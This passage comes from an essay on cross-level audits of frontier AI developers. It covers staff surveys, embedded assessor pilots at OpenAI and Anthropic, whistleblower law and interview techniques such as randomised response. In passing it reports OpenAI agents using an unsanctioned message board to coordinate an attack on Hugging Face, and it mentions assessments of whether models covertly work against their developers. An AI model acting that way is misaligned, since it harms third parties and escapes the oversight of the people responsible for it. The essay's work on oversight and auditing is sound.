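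A reviewer who saw only that team's file would have found completed templates. The dates might have shown that the staff had waited to complete them, but not why. The staff knew about the templates but thought them irrelevant, so the gap was in belief and priority rather than knowledge.

Nahar and colleagues also tested a way to narrow this gap. They ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Participants who read vivid stories of harm that systems like theirs might cause spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary stories.

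The evidence is still thin. The researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings at one organisation and weren't allowed to record them. They saw little of the data scientists' daily work, and they did not report asking executives what they thought the templates were achieving.

### What Anthropic asked its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about how its Claude models were changing their work. The company published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, staff estimated that they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to check what Claude produced.

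The project shows that a developer can question dozens of frontline staff in about a month and publish some of their doubts. It was about productivity, so it can't show whether Anthropic's executives and engineers agree about safety rules. Employees did not answer anonymously, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might have wanted to make Claude look good.

Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users on its staff reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. In comments that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, said he suspected that these figures were inflated. In a randomised trial that METR ran earlier in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

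Anthropic later used its employees' opinions to argue, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company's existing tests of the model's autonomy had mostly become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The report stated that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

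METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box.
- METR doubted that staff could judge accurately how AI affected their work, given its own trials, or how capable a model they had barely used might become.
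- The wording hinted at the expected answer. The survey told staff that it would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify their answers, but did not do the same with people whose answers implied low risk.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

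METR considered the first two problems significant and the others minor. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up messages, and found no reason in them to think that anyone had been strongly pressured. Anthropic said that the five had been answering an easier or different question, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

That may well be right, but following up only with people who gave one kind of answer still biases the result. Some people who ticked "unlikely" may also have misread the question, and nobody gave them a chance to change their answers. The company could have followed up with all 16, or had an outsider do it without knowing each person's answer.

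The sample size also matters more if the aim is to find out whether anyone disagrees. If Anthropic had picked 16 researchers at random and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of its researchers could still have said yes if asked (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A cross-level auditor looking for a minority view would need to interview more people or choose those who had used the model most.

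One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this in a revised report and to make clear that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use.

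Feynman learned more from the engineers at Marshall by having them write down a number. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic let staff answer the survey with any percentage, or at least add an option for a chance below 1%. Anthropic could also ask its executives the same question before they see the researchers' answers. The published accounts of the survey don't compare answers by seniority.

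### One answer for the whole company

Other outsiders, such as the Future of Life Institute with its questionnaires, have put questions to AI developers and received a single official reply from each company. One developer told the institute that only certain outside tests came before broad internal use. That reply gave the company's position but didn't show whether its engineers would have given the same answer. A questionnaire can still commit a company to a statement that others can check later.

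METR carried out a much deeper exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, using information the companies supplied. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR tested the models' capabilities itself but relied more on what the companies told it about their monitoring.

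The companies could withdraw at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR would not reveal that they had taken part. They could also redact or anonymise that information. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that it needed good relationships with them and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Such omissions would be a bigger problem for a cross-level audit, where many of the most useful findings would be unflattering and hard to prove.

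METR has interviewed employees in other projects. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic using internal documents, written answers and interviews with what it called "key employees". Such employees are well placed to explain how a safeguard is supposed to work, but an auditor also needs to interview other staff to learn whether it works that way day to day.

From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and used staff surveys and internal data on models and computing power (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. This study again examined research speed, not whether executives and staff agreed about how the company was run.

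Outsiders can do little to check this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about this, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

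The same project showed that a company's public answer can be firmer than its private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement fairly summarized the best guess but left out most of the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR needed the private documents to see how unsure the company was, but it didn't need to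 compare answers from different levels of the company.

In August 2026, METR investigated the behavior of OpenAI agents that had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A cross-level auditor would also have asked about the staff, including who first noticed the message board, whom they told, and what the executives believed that week about the agents' isolation.

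Outside evaluators may soon have more chances to ask such questions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues consider earlier pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI valuable but limited in scope.

### What OpenAI's board did not hear

A boardroom dispute at OpenAI revealed the best-documented gap between levels at a frontier developer. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within days.

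Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model already available for more than eight months. Whether the board needed to know in advance therefore depends partly on how important the launch looked at the time.

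OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases. In The Wall Street Journal in 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that this board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing the unreleased model in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

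Toner found the problem with the features by asking for the records, so a careful document review could have found it too. The test in India was harder to find that way, because a review of approvals would not include a release that nobody had submitted for approval. Directors learned of it only because an employee happened to meet one of them and chose to mention it. An auditor could avoid relying on chance meetings by regularly asking engineers, and then the chief executive, whether any model had been released without approval.

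Even Microsoft's official answer was wrong at first. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about the Indian test. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had used an early version. The spokesman may only have been repeating what colleagues told him.

This is one episode, and the account of it was pieced together by journalists and people on one side of a bitter dispute. Nothing suggests that the test hurt anyone, but the episode was still a governance failure because the directors were relying on a control that wasn't working.

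After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor cited these conclusions in his reply to Toner's interview.

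WilmerHale may have gathered the most thorough set of interviews about governance at any frontier developer. But without the full report, outsiders can't tell how many frontline staff it interviewed, whether it asked them the same questions as executives, or what anyone said about the safety approvals.

### The people who left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

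Leike's remark about products is a judgement that a colleague could sincerely dispute, but his complaint about computing power is much easier to check. OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. An auditor with access to the allocation records could settle this in a day or two.

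Some current employees had similar complaints. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before staff knew the results. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both accounts could be accurate if staff ran every required test but had too little time to think about the results. An auditor could confirm from records which tests were run, but would have to ask the testers what they would have done with another two weeks.

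Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company similar powers. The signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause, but the case is a good reason for auditors to ask executives what a policy does before showing it to them. OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

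People who leave and speak publicly tend to be unhappier than those who stay, and some have a book, a new company or a cause to promote. Those who stay have reasons to speak positively, since they depend on the company for their salary and much of their wealth. This makes the letter supporting Altman hard to interpret. Nearly the whole staff signed it, but the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares, and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out.

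A former employee's account is therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how many people agree. After Leike's resignation, an auditor could have interviewed everyone who had been on his team in the previous year, including those who stayed, and asked each separately which requests for computing power the company had refused. The auditor could then have asked the executives who made those decisions how much they thought the team had received.

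## Who may interview staff at AI developers, and can staff speak freely?

No auditor could have interviewed Leike's former colleagues without OpenAI's permission, and their answers would have been of little use if they were afraid to speak. The people who interview a developer's staff might be its internal auditors, an outside auditor it hires, an embedded assessor, or a regulator. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer for a time, with negotiated access to systems and staff.

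| Interviewer | Source of authority | Access to staff | Who reads the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | A mandate from the board | Anyone relevant, under professional standards | The board and executives |
| Hired auditor | A contract with the company | Whoever the contract allows | The company, and the public if the contract allows |
| Embedded assessor | A negotiated agreement | At OpenAI, mainly people the company has approved | The public, after the company has removed confidential material |
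| Regulator | A statute | Anyone, if the law includes a power to compel testimony | Officials, and sometimes a court |

### Auditors on the payroll

Listed companies and banks usually have an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI developer could build one. Professional standards call for internal auditors to have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need, which is more access than an outsider is likely to get.

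They class interviews, walkthroughs and incident records as "operational information". Without this information, they argue, auditors can judge how a control is designed but not whether it works. They call it the only way to detect a difference between documented processes and real behaviour. That is slightly too strong, because an access log, which they class as technical information, can also show that staff used a model before it was tested.

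Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to be the cheapest kind and to delay launches least, because these audits rely mostly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs. But an auditor who looks only at governance can miss technical problems. Equifax, a credit agency, had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it had left a known vulnerability unpatched.

The main weakness of internal auditors is their lack of independence. Outsiders may distrust a company's audit of itself, and an engineer may worry that the colleague interviewing him will be managing his team next year. Gomez and colleagues suggest employing a chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

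In late 2025, they found little evidence that anyone was providing this kind of assurance about how frontier developers were governed. Such assurance might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022, when they learned about the test in India only by chance, because an internal auditor would have had a duty to tell them.

### Outsiders with a contract or a subpoena

A hired auditor has only the access her contract allows, while regulators can have much stronger powers. American state attorneys general can generally subpoena documents and testimony when they suspect a company of breaking the law. But an engineer who testifies under subpoena will probably have a lawyer present and say as little as possible. Such testimony may establish what happened on a particular date, but it is a poor way to learn why a whole team ignores a rule.

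Governments also test AI models without using legal powers. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not verify that the final version of its safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the testers. If an institute needs a company's goodwill to test a model, it has no obvious way to insist on interviewing the company's engineers.

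### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded assessors became prominent after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing a finished model. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a company's safeguards and working habits can matter as much to safety as the model's own behaviour. Executives and engineers are especially likely to give different accounts of those safeguards and habits.

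That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" and pledged that OpenAI would provide it. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

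About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that employee-like access give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They say the company should grant requests for further access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell evaluators that reason. Their list of ways to learn from staff includes interviews, questionnaires, meetings and internal messaging channels. An evaluator with all of these could carry out most of an interview audit across every level of the company, if the agreement also let her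 question executives.

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they give the company time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that executives misunderstand how their company works, since publishing that wouldn't help anyone break in.

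### Three dismissals

Two days after Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this, and wrote in a joint letter that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

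These details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article that Koch (2026) wrote with two others. All three either help AI whistleblowers or have worked at a frontier developer, and they openly criticize OpenAI. They complain that the company repeated its accusation without publishing evidence. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons for not publishing evidence against former staff, so the lack of published evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview after the firings to Roose and Newton (2026), in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, and said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

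The firings may lead cautious staff to give shorter answers in interviews, whichever account is correct. If the three researchers are right, talking to evaluators can get someone fired from OpenAI. If the company is right, staff have learned that they can be fired for sharing information in the wrong way, and many of them may not know exactly what is allowed. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, though, and some staff may have become more willing to talk because the firings angered them.

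OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving every employee a written list of what they may tell an assessor. An auditor should ask for such a list before her first interview and ask staff at each level what they think it permits.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI said access would depend on the assessment and could include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

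| Assessor | Subject | Published terms that affect interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Pre-approved staff, and limits on publishing what they say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, which includes models and records |
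| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Access to models, tests and documents, with no mention of interviews |

The rules for Apollo's contact with staff are the most detailed. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and they may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

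A company has legitimate reasons for such a list. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators on site may come across trade secrets by accident, and a list keeps them away from teams whose work is unrelated to theirs. But the rule also means that OpenAI would find out about any engineer who approached an assessor with an unexpected concern, so an employee worried about retaliation would probably keep quiet.

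Another rule bars Apollo from using information from conversations with employees in what it publishes, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Requiring support for a single person's account is normal. The NRC does the same at nuclear plants, and financial auditors don't rely on interviews alone. But the NRC's own assessors decide whether they have enough support, while at OpenAI one of the two ways to get an account published is for the company to confirm it. Suppose eight engineers tell an assessor they believe launches come before safety tests, and the executives believe the opposite. No log records what the engineers believe, and the executives are unlikely to confirm it. Unless eight matching accounts count as independent proof, the assessor could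 not publish the disagreement, which is what a cross-level audit is mainly designed to find.

OpenAI can also ask for redactions before Apollo Research's two reports are published. It may remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

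Transluce has a tighter restriction, because it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An audit of whether staff use new models before testing them would be about those models. The complete report, including any results withheld from the public, will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce declined payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot and will report which requests for access the company refused, but OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent.

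### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots." She also objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an assessor can't see who asked for an exception or who objected, and has to rely on people remembering and choosing to mention it. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back.

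OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

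Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI is running them voluntarily and with credible partners, but he also thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Access to model checkpoints and training records may suit an assessor studying a model's behaviour. It is much less suitable for studying how the company makes decisions, and none of the four seems to have that as its main task.

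Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give (Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026)). He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while talks continued. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result, and Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

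The talks were still going on in early December, so OpenAI may yet widen the access. The dispute suggests that an auditor's contract should name the teams, models and levels of management she will cover, because a phrase such as "relevant training data" lets the company decide what is relevant.

Anthropic's programme is further along in some ways. Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement rather than a pilot with an end date, and METR's evaluators have already interviewed staff there. But Anthropic does not seem to have published rules as detailed as Apollo's on whom evaluators may approach, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses an approved list too. Its redactions to METR's report also limit what they can check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings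 have little influence on the company's decisions.

### What the law requires

Laws in California, Illinois and New York now cover frontier developers, as does a European code of practice. None of them seems to give an auditor a right to interview staff.

The Illinois law, SB 315, comes closest to requiring such interviews. Large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The first audits are due in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement doesn't mention interviews. An auditor could refuse to confirm that a company follows its framework until she has spoken to the people who do the work, but the company could look for a less demanding auditor the following year.

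California's SB 53 does not require outside audits, but it protects some whistleblowers. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees, or silence them by contract, for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Two details matter for interviews:

- The protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer at the invented developer, who simply used a model before its test, may not qualify.
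- It applies to reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Hired auditors and embedded assessors aren't on this list.

An employee could therefore have stronger protection for telling an internal auditor about a problem than for telling an independent one. Legislators could fix this odd result by adding auditors to the list. Other California law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected illegality, but it also mainly covers reports to government bodies or people inside the company.

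New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act doesn't appear to require outside audits or include its own whistleblower protection, but a general New York law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

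The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, developers should promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and are familiar with the company's safety framework. Others are that staff get a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy and that nobody faces retaliation for going to the authorities. The surveys come close to the part of a cross-level audit that covers frontline staff. But the company can run them itself, and it doesn't have to ask its executives the same questions or publish the answers.

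The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, so Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit as a way to comply. The code requires independent outside evaluators too, but to evaluate models rather than the company.

Some developers also have their own policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation, confirms that staff may go to government agencies, and provides an anonymous hotline. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called it the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier developer, when Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. The January 2026 version of the policy lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. An engineer who messages an auditor from his private phone might therefore be breaking a rule, so the auditor has good reason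 to get the company to approve a private channel in advance.

### Fear, contracts and money

Even with good access, an auditor can get false or thin answers. The most obvious reason is fear of retaliation, and the best remedy for it is to select interviewees at random. If the auditor draws the names from the full staff list herself, managers can't send her only their happiest people, and being interviewed doesn't mean that someone volunteered to complain. She should also promise to interview everyone she draws for about the same length of time, so that a long interview doesn't suggest that an employee disclosed a problem.

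Random selection doesn't hide who took part, because AI developers can see calendars and door records. The auditor can ask the company to promise not to retaliate and then check a year later what happened to the people she interviewed, but this is weak protection because retaliation against a few people is hard to distinguish from normal turnover. If she interviews 60 people at a company where 10% of staff leave each year, she should expect 6 to have left, and there is about a 14% chance that 9 or more will have left by luck alone.

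Confidentiality agreements are easier to deal with. The company can sign a waiver that names the auditor and allows staff to tell her anything relevant, and she can give each person a copy at the start of the interview. However, the company can waive only its own rights, so any secrecy imposed by a customer or a government would still apply. Staff may also distrust the waiver, particularly at OpenAI after the dispute over departing employees' equity.

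Shares give people a reason to protect the company even if they aren't afraid of it. If an engineer has $3 million in shares and a damaging report lowers their value by 10%, he loses $300,000. Executives usually hold much more, so they have more reason to sound confident, and answers could differ between levels even when everyone knows the same things. The auditor can't remove this incentive, but she can include contractors and recent hires, who have less at stake but also know less about how the company used to work. Former employees may know more, although many keep their shares.

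### Coaching and loyalty

Companies can prepare their staff for interviews. At Boeing, for example, company lawyers briefed some of the people who spoke to the expert panel. A briefing may be harmless, for instance if it explains what information is secret, but it can also suggest the answers the company wants. The auditor should keep the company's lawyers and managers out of the interviews, ask each interviewee what they were told beforehand, and request a copy of any written briefing.

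Keeping company lawyers out of an interview doesn't undo any coaching they gave beforehand. It can also be unfair to employees who may have broken a rule, so they should be free to bring their own lawyers. The auditor can make coaching less effective by asking about specific events. A company can easily teach fifty people to say "Safety comes first here", but it would find it much harder to teach them consistent accounts of the last time they opened a new model. Honest memories also differ, so the auditor shouldn't treat every inconsistency as a sign of coaching.

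If the company's lawyers commission the interviews, legal privilege in the United States may let the company keep the notes secret. It would be better for the board to hire the auditor directly, under a contract that settles in advance what she may publish.

Many people join AI developers because they believe in what the company is trying to do. They may be frank with colleagues but worry that a journalist or a rival would exploit the same criticism. An auditor can explain exactly who will read their answers, and can ask what they would fix first if they ran their team, which lets them criticise the company while trying to help it. These approaches may not work on people who are protecting a friend. If an engineer says the tests are excellent, the auditor often can't tell whether the engineer believes it or is shielding the testing team.

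### When a quotation identifies the speaker

Some safety teams have only three or four members. If a report quotes "a researcher who works on containment", everyone at the company may know who it was. The usual remedy is to report results only by group and publish nothing about groups of fewer than, say, ten people.

Group figures can still reveal what individuals said. If all twelve members of a team say that their manager ignores test results, the manager knows what each one said. Readers can also subtract one figure from another. Suppose a report states that 7 of the 20 people in a department said they had seen a skipped test, and that 5 of those 7 were among the 18 people in its two larger teams. The other two must then be the only two people in the remaining team.

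Before publishing her tables, the auditor has to check them for combinations of details that could identify an interviewee. Reporting results by group also hides details that would make a finding useful, such as which team skipped a test. She can sometimes get these details from records instead, without identifying any interviewee. Executives are the hardest group to protect, because a company may have only eight, and "an executive who opposed the launch" may describe only one of them. It may be more honest to tell executives from the start that she can't promise them anonymity.

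### Answering with a die

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even from the auditor interviewing them. In one later version, each person privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Regardless of the truth, anyone who rolls a 1 says yes and anyone who rolls a 6 says no. Everyone else answers truthfully. The auditor never sees the die, so she can't tell whether a particular yes is an admission.

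She can still estimate how many people did it. If $\pi$ is the true share and $\lambda$ is the share who say yes, then

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{3}\pi, \qquad \pi = \frac{\lambda - 1/6}{2/3}$$

Suppose she asks 120 engineers whether they used a new model in the past year before its required test was finished, and 44 say yes. About 20 people should have rolled a 1 and said yes automatically, and about 20 should have rolled a 6 and said no. That leaves about 80 truthful answers, 24 of them yes, so she estimates that 30% of the engineers used a model before its test was finished.

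The extra privacy makes the estimate less precise. Its 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 8 if all 120 engineers had answered a direct question honestly. She would need roughly 300 engineers to reduce the margin to 8. With only eight executives, the margin would be about 50 points, so the method is too imprecise to measure a gap at the top of a company.

The protection is also incomplete. In this example, about 68% of the people who say yes have used an untested model, compared with 30% of engineers overall. A manager who learned that an engineer had said yes would have good reason to suspect them, though no proof. Some people will realise this and say no even when they roll a 1, which makes the estimate too low. The auditor can reduce the problem by letting people practise with a harmless question first and by not recording who gave which answer.

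An auditor using randomised response also can't find out why engineers used the model early, because a follow-up question would reveal whether a yes was real. The auditor could use the die to estimate how common the practice is and ask about the reasons in ordinary interviews, where an engineer can describe how his team handles new models without saying what he did.

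## How would such an audit of an AI developer be run?

Financial auditors already question people at several levels of a company about fraud. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, they ask the board's audit committee, managers and employees "with varying levels of authority" what they know about it. If the answers conflict, the auditors have to find evidence that explains why.

An auditor can use much the same method to check a promise in an AI developer's frontier safety framework. Suppose a developer has 400 frontline staff, 40 managers, 8 executives and a board of directors, and the auditor's contract gives her the access she needs.

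### 1. Choose claims that could turn out to be false

METR lists the common elements of developers' safety frameworks, which include commitments on when to test a model and when to halt its deployment. Many of these commitments are too vague to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve frameworks overall scores between 8% and 34%, and found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, which makes those commitments almost impossible to break.

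The auditor should pick three to five claims that a specific event would disprove. One might be "no model is used internally before its danger tests are complete", which a single earlier login would disprove.

She then has to define the terms. "Used internally" is the hardest because the line between research and deployment is blurred. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that systems in everyday use can escape the rules by counting as research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does work such as AI research, safety evaluation or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Delaney and colleagues also include released models that staff can use with fewer safety filters. For this claim, the simplest definition is any use by anyone outside the testing group, including automated agents.

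Testers need an exception because they have to use a model to test it. When Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, it let a small group use the model but kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. With earlier models, staff could start using a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready.

The auditors need to list which tests they mean by "danger tests". One developer told the Future of Life Institute that it completed external tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack skills before broad internal use, which leaves open what it did about biological weapons. The auditors also need to define the date on which testing counts as "complete", preferably the day a named person signs the results.

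A company can also keep this promise and get little protection from it. Anthropic ran about a dozen quick checks in its 24 hours and later concluded that the checks had not covered long tasks well enough, partly because a small group of users could not try the model in as many situations as the whole company would. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access. The auditor should therefore include a second claim about what the company does when staff find a problem after the tests.

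### 2. Map who decides, who implements and who works under the rule

For each claim, the auditor lists the people who set the rule, grant exceptions to it, carry it out and work under it. She can start from the organisation chart, but she should ask everyone on her list who else is involved. At the invented developer, for example, the policy mentions only the testing team, but the tools team controls who can open a model.

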